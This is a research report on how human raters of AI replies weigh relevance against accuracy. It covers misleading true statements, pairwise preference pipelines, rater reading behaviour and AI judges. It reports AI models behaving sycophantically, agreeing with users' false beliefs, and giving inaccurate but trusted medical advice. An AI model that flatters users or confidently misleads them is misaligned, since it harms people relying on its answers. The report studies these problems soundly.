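The penalty for not answering depends partly on why people think the speaker did it. Some listeners to the debate may have remembered the question and noticed that the speaker didn't directly answer it, but still thought well of him because they believed he honestly saw health care as the underlying cause of the drug problem.

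### True statements that leave a false belief

A near miss leaves out information, and it can also mislead readers who assume that everything in it bears on their question. *When intents to educate can misinform* (Powell, Bian and Markman, 2020) shows how much we rely on this assumption with the sentence "It looks like rain today." The sentence means no when it answers a suggestion of a picnic, but perhaps yes when it answers someone who asks if the drought will ever end.

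A speaker can exploit this failure to notice by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a buyer asks if a car needs any maintenance, and the seller, who knows that it does, replies, "It's a great car, it's always run beautifully." This may be true, but it answers a question about the car's past, and the buyer will probably conclude that no work is due.

Powell and colleagues thought that well-meaning writers could do the same by accident, and found examples on the American Diabetes Association's website. One page addressed whether overweight people will eventually develop type 2 diabetes. It called weight a risk factor, but then emphasized family history, ethnicity and age, said that too many people ignore these, and added that most overweight people never develop the disease. A reader who assumes that these points are there for a reason may conclude that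 weight hardly matters. The rewritten version says that being overweight does increase the risk, though the other factors also play a role.

They rewrote five explanations in this way and tested them on 296 people. Each person read five statements about diabetes that the website had labelled "myths", either as written or rephrased as questions. The statements or questions came with the original explanations, the rewritten ones or none. Everyone then judged whether ten further statements about diabetes were true.

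The original explanations cut the odds of a correct judgement by nearly half compared with no explanation. People who read the rewritten versions did better than those who read the originals. However, when the statements appeared as questions, the rewritten explanations weren't reliably better than no explanation, so the rewriting seems to have removed the harm without teaching readers much.

The difference was most striking for the true statement that people with diabetes have a weakened immune system and are more likely to get serious infections. The original page began by denying that they are more likely to get "a cold or another illness", and mentioned serious complications from flu only at the end. The rewritten version put these complications in the first sentence. Among people who had also read the "myths", 41% of those given the original explanations judged the statement correctly,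 compared with 76% of those given the rewritten ones.

These results don't show how much of the harm came from irrelevance, because Powell and colleagues also removed vague wording, cut some details and changed the order, often within the same explanation. Not everything in the originals was strictly true, either. If "another illness" includes pneumonia, the page was wrong to say that people with diabetes are no more likely to get one.

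Unlike the audiences in the debate experiments, the people in this study were reading, so they had no speaker to like or dislike. They still came away with false beliefs, even when a clearly worded question appeared next to the explanation. Having the question in view doesn't help readers who assume that the text beside it answers the question.

The solstice reply from the seasons example could mislead in the same way. "The seasons follow Earth's yearly trip around the Sun" is true, but someone who takes it as the reason for the seasons may conclude that summer comes when Earth is nearer the Sun, the same mistake the orbit reply makes openly. A rater might prefer the solstice reply to the orbit reply because every statement in it is true, even though it can leave the asker with the same false belief.

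### From a debate audience to a rater

A rater is in roughly the same position as the viewers in the fourth debate study who had the question on screen. A rater can also reread a reply, and has no face or voice to judge. These conditions should make it easier to notice when a reply answers a similar but different question. However, the 94% of readers who matched the speech to health care read it without a question, so their result is weaker evidence than it seems that raters would notice the mismatch. Someone who has just read a question about drugs may interpret the speech as an answer to it.

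Raters also have a task, usually to choose the better reply. This task could affect them like the instruction to check for dodges, or more like the instruction to think about how much one likes the speakers. That depends on what raters look at when they compare replies, and on whether their guidelines tell them to check that each reply answers the prompt.

None of these studies gave people two answers to compare. Comparison could make an unanswered question much easier to notice, because raters can use a real answer to see what the other reply leaves out. The solstice reply, for example, fairly obviously gives dates but no cause when read next to the reply about the tilted axis. Comparison doesn't help in this way if neither reply answers the question. It could even hurt a real answer that is clumsily written, if raters react to awkward prose as the debate audience reacted to "um" and "uh".

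The length of the prompt probably matters too. Rogers and Norton warn that captions in televised debates are often too vague, and that a caption such as "the economy" could make a dodge easier, because an answer can fit it without fitting the question. Raters have the full prompt, but if it is long, they may work from a rough mental summary. A rater who remembers only that the prompt was about the seasons will find nothing wrong with the solstice reply.

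## How are pairwise preference judgements collected?

When raters choose between two replies, developers often also ask how much better the chosen one is. In the more careful projects, several raters judge the same pair, and the developers combine their votes and discard pairs on which the raters disagree strongly.

Raters' written guidelines tell them whether to favour responsiveness or accuracy in some cases where the two conflict, but the guidelines don't always favour the same one. Two recent sets from the chipmaker NVIDIA put following the prompt's instructions ahead of factual correctness. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT put truthfulness first for most tasks.

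### From the screen to the stored label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes about 9,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. Most of the prompts came from chatbot users, so raters were judging answers to other people's questions.

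Raters in the 2025 project saw a prompt, often with some earlier conversation, and two replies by different models. They first scored each reply from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, wordiness and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two replies on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with steps for "better" and "slightly better" in between, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

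The scale has no zero because Wang and colleagues left out the option of a tie in 2024 to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look for small differences. Raters who see no difference still have to choose, and the 2025 guidelines tell them to slightly prefer the shorter reply. Some of the weak preferences in the data may therefore reflect only length. If both replies are too bad to be worth ranking, the rater can choose "neither response is valid".

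Raters could use a search engine to check facts, but the 2025 project banned AI tools. The guidelines include no time limit. Raters had to skip certain prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so data collected under these rules should contain hardly any questions like the earlier example about a medicine's dose.

The order of the replies may have had a small effect. In the 2024 data, raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies by chance. In the 2025 data, raters showed almost no overall preference for either position.

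Both projects asked for three to five independent votes on each pair, and the researchers turned them into one label as follows:

1. Keep the three votes that are closest together and drop any others.
2. Discard the pair if those three votes are still more than two points apart.
3. Average the three votes and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the pair out of reward model training if the result is 0.

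If the votes on a pair are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair is removed. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 pass the second step, but their average rounds to 0, so the pair is not used to train the reward model. In the 2024 data, the second step removed 10% of the pairs, and 22% had an average that rounded to 0.

This procedure removes careless votes, but it can also remove the only attentive rater's vote. Suppose four people compare the tilted-axis answer with the solstice reply from the seasons example. Three of them don't notice that the solstice reply explains when the seasons begin instead of why they happen. They find it slightly better written and give it votes of 1, 1 and 2. The fourth notices and votes −2. The procedure drops the fourth vote and stores a slight preference for the solstice reply, with no record of the disagreement.

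In public arenas such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompts, read two replies from unnamed models and vote. Because visitors know what they meant by the question, they can tell better than a hired rater whether a reply addresses it. They may be worse than a hired rater at judging accuracy, since people often ask questions because they don't know the answer.

### Does following the prompt come before being right?

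The 2024 guidelines list four criteria in order of priority: instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity. When criteria conflict, the higher one should take precedence. Instruction following is close to responsiveness as this report uses the term, since it covers everything the prompt asks for or implies.

The 2025 guidelines put overall helpfulness first and a combined criterion of correctness and completeness second. Within the second, they tell raters to look at instruction following and then at factual accuracy. They also say an error matters more when it concerns what the user asked. In their example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One reply correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong, and the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first reply, although it contains two errors and the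 other only one.

In OpenAI's 2022 evaluation instructions, Ouyang and colleagues told raters that for most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful. Raters could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless reply only if it was much more helpful and didn't concern a high-stakes subject.

These two sets of instructions can lead to opposite choices between the same replies. The orbit reply gives a false cause of the seasons, while the solstice reply gives true dates. Under the NVIDIA guidelines, the orbit reply is better because it at least offers a cause. Under the OpenAI instructions, the solstice reply is better because a false central claim is more than slightly untruthful. Read literally, the OpenAI instructions would even rank the octopus reply above the orbit reply. However, they were written for evaluating the finished model, and the raters whose comparisons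 trained InstructGPT's reward model may have been given different ones.

The NVIDIA procedure may filter out the off-topic comparison between the orbit and octopus replies. One of the 2024 examples is a question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two replies say 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, so raters should mark neither as valid. A rater could reasonably do the same with a false explanation of the seasons and a true statement about octopuses. In the 2025 project, one such vote was enough to remove a pair. Clean examples of a relevant falsehood paired with an irrelevant truth are already rare, and the filtering is therefore likely to remove those that exist.

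Some projects leave it more to raters to decide how to weigh relevance against accuracy. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues asked people to choose the more helpful of two replies, using instructions adapted from those that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote for its raters in 2022. "Helpful" could cover both relevance and truth, and two raters may balance them differently.

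Wang and colleagues had a language model label the factors mentioned in the explanations that raters wrote for the 2024 dataset. It found relevance in 36.7% of them and truthfulness in 16.0%. This is weak evidence that relevance counted for more, because raters have little reason to mention truth when both replies are accurate, and their guidelines had told them to put instruction following first. The categories also overlap, and the model found some discussion of correctness, defined more broadly, in 61.4% of the explanations.

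### Why compare pairs instead of scoring each reply?

The usual argument for pairwise judgements is that people find it hard to use a rating scale consistently. Two raters may give the same reply a 4 and a 5 but still agree on which of two replies is better.

Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, used both scoring and pairwise comparison on the same kind of material. Language models generated answers to people's worries about vaccines, and each answer was meant to connect to an opinion the reader held, such as strong support for the military. Some raters scored how well each answer did this from 1 to 5, while others compared two answers and could call them equal. The raters who compared answers agreed on 57.3% of labels, against 44.2% for those who scored them.

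Part of this gap comes from ties. Scoring left 19.5% of pairs tied, compared with 8.5% for direct comparison, and more ties give two raters more ways to disagree. Raters who guessed, but produced ties at these rates and otherwise split evenly between the two answers, would agree about 43% of the time with comparisons and 36% with scores. By this rough estimate, ties explain about half of the 13-point gap. The raters were judging one narrow quality, so the result may not carry over to overall preference.

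The NVIDIA data suggest that comparisons also pick up differences too small to show on a five-point scale. In the 2024 dataset, raters consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But the difference between two replies' scores correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90, so the scores contained most of the information. However, 2025 work by Dsouza and Kovatchev, cited by De Langis and colleagues, found pairwise comparisons and ratings about equally reliable.

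The choice of raters can matter at least as much as the method. For a second round, Stureborg and colleagues invited back only the 8% who had done best on the tutorial, and agreement on pairs rose from 57.3% to 73.2%. These raters were probably more careful, and they earned more. But the tutorial scores were based on answers the researchers had chosen, so choosing the top scorers may also have favoured people who shared the researchers' judgement.

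Stureborg and colleagues compare their agreement figures with those from earlier projects, listing 77.3% for InstructGPT, 73% for OpenAI's work on summaries and 63% for Anthropic's 2022 data. With only two choices, raters who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and raters made mistakes independently, 63% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 75% of the time, and 77.3% would mean about 87%.

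Raters' mistakes are often not independent, though. If every rater believes the orbit story, they will all agree and be wrong. High agreement therefore can't show that raters check facts or notice near misses. Raters who agree on an overall choice may still disagree about which statements are false, as the next section discusses.

Measured agreement is higher still after filtering. Wang and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.84 after they dropped the outlying votes and the most disputed pairs, and to 0.88 after they also dropped the pairs that averaged 0. The raw figure is a better guide to how often raters agree on a pair, because the higher figures cover only the data that reached the reward model.

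### Do separate scores keep relevance and accuracy apart?

A single choice also leaves out opinions that the rater would have given if asked. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) edited AI-written answers so that they explained things less laboriously, and had people compare them with real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They preferred the edited AI answers in 67.4% of pairs, but when asked about authorship, they more often judged the real answers to be written by humans.

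An obvious remedy is to ask about relevance and accuracy separately. NVIDIA's five scores, which look like an attempt at this, don't quite separate the two. The 2025 guidelines define correctness as both getting the facts right and doing everything the prompt asked, and a reply that is "completely irrelevant to the prompt" gets the lowest score, 1. The octopus reply would therefore get 1 for correctness even though every statement in it is true. It would probably also get 1 for coherence, because the guidelines list irrelevance there too.

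The checkboxes beside the scores better record how the two replies differ. They include "contains incorrect information", "misses one or more specific prompt requirement(s)" and "contains irrelevant information". A careful rater would tick only the first for the orbit reply and only the other two for the octopus reply. A developer who keeps only the scores would lose this distinction.

Separate scores can also be combined later. In the UltraFeedback dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than human raters, scored each reply for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. According to Wang and colleagues, others later turned the dataset into preference data by averaging the four scores and treating the reply with the highest average as the chosen one. A high score for truthfulness can then offset a low score for instruction following, and vice versa, at a rate nobody deliberately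 chose.

There is little evidence so far that training on separate scores produces a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five scores and another to predict helpfulness alone. They tested both on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which the reward model should give the better reply the higher score. The results were nearly the same:

| What the reward model learned from | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the harder chat pairs |
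|---|---|---|
| All five scores | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Helpfulness score only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness score first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% | 85.7% |

The five-score model did slightly better on the harder chat pairs and slightly worse overall, but gaps this small could be noise. Scores and comparisons seem to be about equally useful, with a small gain from using both. In 2025, Wang and colleagues argued that RewardBench was no longer a good test of the best reward models, because those models scored close to the maximum and GPT-4 had supplied some of the supposedly right answers. RewardBench also wasn't designed to test whether a reward model can distinguish relevance from accuracy, so separate scores could help a model do this without improving its RewardBench results.

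Written explanations didn't help in the same experiments. A model trained to write a rater's reasons before choosing a reply reached 88.1%, while one trained only to name the better reply reached 90.0%. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the explanations free-form, so more structured reasons might work better.

### What do raters read before they choose?

Raters have to compare a reply with the prompt to notice that it doesn't quite answer it, so it matters how they divide their attention between the two. De Langis and colleagues studied this with 1,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They recruited 300 native English speakers online and gave each ten pairs, so three people judged every pair.

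Raters saw the prompt and both replies together, but the text was blurred and they had to move the mouse over it to read it. The researchers used the mouse's path as a stand-in for eye movements, which are hard to record accurately without special equipment. They counted a part as reread if a rater left it and later came back for at least a second. Raters reread something in 54% of comparisons.

| Part of the screen | Average length | Share of comparisons in which raters reread it |
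|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 84 words | 26.1% |
| Reply the rater chose | 142 words | 38.4% |
| Reply the rater rejected | 130 words | 25.4% |

Among raters who reread anything, 74% ended by rereading the reply they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check. If so, raters were more inclined to confirm that their chosen reply was good than to confirm that the other was bad.

Keeping the question on screen greatly improved recall in the debate experiment, but raters didn't reread the prompt in three-quarters of comparisons here, which suggests that having it on screen doesn't guarantee they will use it. Some may still have checked the replies against the prompt, since a rater can remember a short prompt, and a half-second glance back to see that the question began with "why" wouldn't count as rereading. The blurring also made looking back more trouble than it is on an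 ordinary screen.

Raters paused on only 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the replies. Some skipping is normal, because readers spend almost no time on words like "the". But the skipped words were concentrated towards the ends of the replies, and raters skipped more words in the reply they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). The researchers suspect that raters often recognise the weaker reply early and stop reading it. If so, raters would favour a reply that starts as if it will answer the question, as the solstice reply does, over one that takes longer to get to the point.

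In one example from the study, a rater compared two replies to a request for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, then went off topic, claiming that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The rater spent a long time on that claim and still chose the reply containing it. We don't know why. The study asked raters for a reason, but the options were "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other", and none was specifically about relevance.

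Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but raters who went back and forth between the two replies disagreed more often. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315). Difficult pairs would explain the last two results, since they make people hesitate and divide opinion. Agreement was low overall. The new raters matched the original Anthropic label 59% of the time, and their agreement with one another was 0.25 on a scale similar to kappa.

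Raters who agreed read about as much of the text (58%) as those who didn't (57%). Skimming could still be harmful, because two raters who both skip the last paragraph will both miss a false statement in it, and may agree for that reason.

A smaller study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), used an eye tracker to record 24 people as they compared replies from an existing preference dataset. Their eyes never settled on about half of the words, which is close to the result with the mouse. They also spent slightly longer per word on rejected replies than on preferred ones (about a fifth of a standard deviation), which may be because the rejected replies were harder to follow.

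However, "rejected" here refers to the label in the original dataset, not the participant's own choice, so the result doesn't show how people read replies they reject themselves. Participants also saw the prompt first and then each reply in turn, so the study is less informative than the mouse study about whether raters go back to check the question.

### How much training still depends on human comparisons?

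Developers still train reward models on human comparisons, alongside automatic checks and AI judges. Wang and colleagues noted in May 2025 that the projects using automatic checks still stress the importance of human feedback for other tasks. Their example is a request for an engaging story, where no program can verify whether the plot is good. Many factual questions fall in between, because they have a right answer but an explanation of it is hard to check automatically.

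GPT-4 acted as the AI judge that labelled the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets. By September 2026, AI judges were a widely used substitute for human labelling in reward modelling, according to Zhang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues object that the judge's accuracy limits the quality of a dataset made this way, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own replies and those of models trained to imitate it.

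Developers can also give an AI judge a written rubric. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that reads a list of criteria, analyses the replies step by step and then scores them. Unlike the human raters' guidelines, this rubric lists relevance as a separate criterion, alongside correctness and instruction following. But during training they penalised the model for the distance between its scores and ranking and those of the human raters. If the raters had marked a true but irrelevant reply as incorrect, the model would have learned to do the same, regardless of the rubric.

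Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, although they had the strongest AI judges available. This suggests that the companies found human judgement worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much of it they used or whether the specialists were comparing pairs. Old human comparisons can also keep influencing new models, because an AI judge trained on them passes on some of those preferences to every model it scores.

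## Do raters of model replies reward relevance over accuracy?

Raters strongly reward relevance, and they judge it more reliably than they judge accuracy. In one project, raters scored a reply to the wrong prompt below a reply to the right one more than 97% of the time, but they missed most of the factual errors the researchers found.

This doesn't show that raters would knowingly choose a false but relevant reply over an accurate but off-topic one. They may not notice the errors, and none of the studies below gave raters that choice while making sure they knew which reply was false.

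### Replies to the wrong prompt

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge 900 texts, most by four language models and the rest by people. The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or how-to instructions. One group of raters scored each reply's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten possible faults each reply had. The faults included going off topic, containing a factual error and refusing a reasonable request.

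Raters saw two replies at a time. In some pairs, called distractor pairs, one reply came from the same model but answered a different prompt. For example, if the prompt asked how to descale a kettle, one reply might give instructions and the other might describe running shoes. Raters scored the off-topic reply lower in over 97% of these pairs.

This looks like the comparison between the orbit and octopus replies in the seasons example, but the relevant reply was an ordinary answer, not one chosen for being wrong. Most of the time, raters were probably comparing a relevant reply that was largely correct with an irrelevant one, so they had no reason to prefer the irrelevant one for its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues included the pairs to check that raters were paying attention, so they made the mismatch easy to see.

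Some of the relevant replies must have contained errors, though. In a later experiment from the same project, the researchers found factual errors in about 20% of ordinary replies. If the rate was the same here, about 20 of every 100 pairs included a relevant reply with an error. The misplaced reply won at most 3 of every 100 pairs, so even if all its wins came against replies with errors, the relevant reply still won at least 17 of those 20 pairs, or 85%.

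That estimate is rough, and it includes small errors and errors that raters may not have noticed. A single wrong detail in a how-to guide is much less serious than the false claim about Earth's orbit, which makes up that entire answer.

### Do raters think an off-topic reply is less factual?

The raters who marked faults mostly judged the misplaced replies sensibly. They marked these replies as off topic and inconsistent with the request, but not as more repetitive, worse formatted or more likely to refuse. However, they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory.

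Moving a reply to a different prompt can't make it contradict itself. Raters also had instructions not to mark correct information as a factual error just because it was irrelevant. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly formed an impression of the whole reply and let it affect their judgement of each fault. The same kind of spillover may have led listeners to think John knew little about the Caribbean.

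A more charitable explanation for the factuality ratings is that some statements are only true or false once we know what they are about. "This model weighs 250 grams" may be true of a running shoe and false of the kettle in the prompt. A summary that says the company cut 200 jobs is hard to check without the article it came from. The instructions told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a rater who couldn't tell which company the summary meant would have struggled to check the claim.

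The how-to guides don't have this problem, because instructions for tying a bowline are right or wrong whatever the prompt was. A separate result for those guides would be a cleaner test of spillover. The extra marks for self-contradiction suggest some spillover, but they don't show how much of the factuality result it explains.

It is harder to learn what raters value from separate scores for relevance and accuracy if one score influences the other. NVIDIA's correctness score combines the two by design. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge them separately, but the raters still seem to have mixed them.

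### Answers to a neighbouring instruction

Near misses need a different test, because a good one should be hard to spot. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built one called LLMBar to find out whether AI judges can recognise which of two replies follows an instruction. It has 419 pairs, and 134 of them are near misses made like this:

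1. Take an instruction from an existing collection and find its closest neighbour in the same collection, ignoring any that are so close that one reply might serve for both.
2. Get a weak model's answer to the original instruction, and an answer to the neighbour from a stronger model or a person.
3. Have four judges based on ChatGPT compare the two replies in both orders, and throw the pair out if most of the eight verdicts are right.
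4. Check the remaining pairs by hand, and edit or remove any in which the first answer isn't clearly better.

The neighbour of an instruction *I* is the instruction *I′* with the highest sim(*I*, *I′*) below ε, where sim measures how close two texts are in meaning and ε is a cut-off that excludes near-duplicates.

The comparison pairs a plain answer to the right question with a more polished answer to a similar one. For example, if the instruction were to explain why Earth has seasons, the stronger model might instead be asked when the seasons begin.

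People did well on these pairs, but they were members of Zeng and colleagues' own team rather than ordinary raters. The team gave 80 pairs from the whole collection to members who hadn't helped to build it, with two people judging each pair. The two judges agreed on 94% of the pairs, and on 57 of the 60 designed to mislead, which include the near misses.

These judges were researchers who were asked which reply better followed the instruction. Their agreement shows that a careful person who knows what to look for can usually spot the fault, but not how often a hired rater would spot it when asked only which reply is better. Zeng and colleagues write that people, too, are often drawn to the more engaging reply, but they didn't test this on ordinary raters.

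The strongest AI judge they tried was GPT-4, in its June 2023 version. Its score depended heavily on how they asked. (The ordinary pairs below come from existing preference data, which the researchers edited so that one reply was clearly better.)

| What GPT-4 did | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reply | 93.5% | 64.2% |
| Chose after reading some general rules | 95.5% | 78.7% |
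| Read the rules and explained its reasoning first | 94.5% | 75.0% |
| Read the rules, then listed criteria and wrote its own answer first | 96.0% | 85.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The rules, one of which was to prioritise whether a reply "honestly executes the instruction", raised GPT-4's score on near misses by more than 14 points. This suggests that GPT-4 could often detect the mismatch but had been giving it too little weight. Asking for reasons didn't help, and Zeng and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning often favoured the more polished reply even more strongly. Writing an answer first may have helped because it gave GPT-4 a real answer to compare with the near miss.

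All of these scores are from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how AI judges perform in 2026. The near misses are also deliberately hard, because Zeng and colleagues removed those that ChatGPT mostly got right. It would be worth testing the rules on human raters, since adding a sentence to their guidelines takes almost no effort.

A reward model trained on human comparisons picked the right reply in only 38.1% of the near-miss pairs, which is worse than guessing. The human raters may not be the cause, because a similar reward model trained on choices by language models did even worse, at 17.9%. The problem could lie in the reward models or in the way the pairs were built.

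### How much does a factual error cost?

Most replies at least try to do what the prompt asks, so we also need to know how much accuracy matters to raters among replies that are all on topic. Hosking and colleagues estimated this using lasso regression to predict a reply's overall score from its faults. The regression gives each fault a weight, the number of points a reply is expected to lose for having it. It also shrinks the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero.

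Six of the ten faults kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller weights. Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single overall score under-represents factuality.

A refusal doesn't give the user what they asked for, so this result fits the idea that raters value responsiveness more than accuracy. But a refusal also leaves the user with nothing, while a reply with one wrong fact may still be mostly useful, so even raters who care a lot about truth could reasonably take off more points for the refusal.

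The raters who gave the overall scores were also not asked to check any facts. They were told to imagine they had sent the prompt and to say how happy they would be with each reply, so a rater who believed a false statement would have no reason to mark the reply down for it.

A third problem is that the fault-markers disagreed about which replies contained factual errors. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A regression tends to give too little weight to a fault that is measured unreliably. Suppose a real error always lowers a reply's score by one point, but only half of the replies marked as wrong contain one. The marked replies will lose half a point on average, and some unmarked replies will lose points too, so the estimated penalty for an error will be less than half a point.

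The raters who marked faults also gave overall scores after working through the list. Their scores were more closely related to almost every fault than the other group's scores were. Checking for a fault therefore seems to make raters give it more weight, although some may just have made their overall score agree with the boxes they had ticked.

### Confident errors and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues then tested whether a reply's tone affects how many errors raters find in it. They added instructions telling the models to answer in a particular style, such as "cautious, defensive and uncertain" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Raters judged 1,500 of the replies without seeing these instructions. The researchers carefully checked 300 replies themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

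The table leaves out replies that refused to answer, which were much more common in the cautious style (24%, compared with 3.5% normally).

| Style | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Off topic: raters | Off topic: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

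In the normal style, raters reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did, but about three-fifths as many cases of irrelevance. The difference was even larger in the assertive style, where raters reported less than a tenth as many factual errors but nearly three-quarters as many cases of irrelevance.

The researchers' figures are uncertain because the 300 replies were split among five styles, with only about 60 in each (the other two styles used simple and complex language). The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. The table compares only overall rates, so we can't tell from it whether raters and researchers marked the same replies. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 4% versus 20%. This comparison is the most direct evidence in the project that raters are better at judging relevance than accuracy.

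Raters found the most factual errors in the cautious replies, while Hosking and colleagues found the fewest there. The researchers noticed that these replies tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters seem to have taken the hesitant tone as a sign of error, much as students judged a professor less knowledgeable for saying "sorta" while explaining brain scans.

Complex language didn't have the same effect. Raters marked factual errors in 5.1% of the replies in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

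Assertive replies also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters reward an assertive tone, or that good replies sound more assertive because they contain more definite information. Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but they treat it as preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

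One of their examples shows why a rater might be right to accept an error. When they asked a model called Command 52B how to make sloe gin, its normal reply was a recipe that wrongly described sloes as prune plums. Someone who knows what sloes are could still use most of that recipe. In the cautious style, the model said it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. That reply openly answers a related question instead, and its account of distilling gin is also wrong.

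### Inaccurate medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then chose 30 answers from each group, along with 30 of the doctors' answers.

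In the second of three experiments, 96 non-experts each rated ten answers from this collection without knowing who or what had written them.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy GPT-3 answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures, though the differences weren't statistically significant. People trusted the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers only 0.2 points more than the low-accuracy ones.

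In one exchange from Shekar and colleagues, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor says no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer is that the surgery may help but that this "is not guaranteed". This answer addresses the question and sounds suitably careful, and most readers could not tell that the doctor disagreed with it.

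The comparison with doctors makes the result look more alarming than it is. People rated the doctors' answers 3.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding and the low-accuracy GPT-3 answers 4.48. Some of the doctors' replies are terse and oddly punctuated. Six other physicians, who judged the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the full set of GPT-3 answers. The "low accuracy" group also included answers that most of the physicians had rated "maybe", so not all of them were plainly wrong.

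People rated each answer separately rather than choosing between two, so the experiment is better evidence of trust than of preference. Its results still suggest how a rater without medical training would choose between a clear but inaccurate answer and a clumsy but accurate one. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and newer models probably give bad advice less often, but that doesn't make readers better at spotting it.

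### Does agreeing with the user beat being right?

A false reply can also appeal to raters by confirming something the user already believes. Such a reply is responsive, so how well it rates also shows how much raters value accuracy when replies are on topic.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in the data on helpfulness that Anthropic published in 2022. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these labels to predict which reply the rater had chosen:

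probability that reply A is chosen = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much raters reward that feature, and the function σ turns the total into a probability.

The equation correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a large model trained on the same data. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, other things being equal. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, and in 2023 it would have missed some errors.

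Sharma and colleagues also compared replies that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written replies that confirmed it. People tended to prefer the truthful reply, but not reliably.

The result from the 2022 data is harder to interpret than it seems, because users are often right. If someone says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, an accurate reply will agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI judge label both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The judge's labels matched human ones about 92% of the time.

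The analysis covered Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset of choices by people in five countries. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
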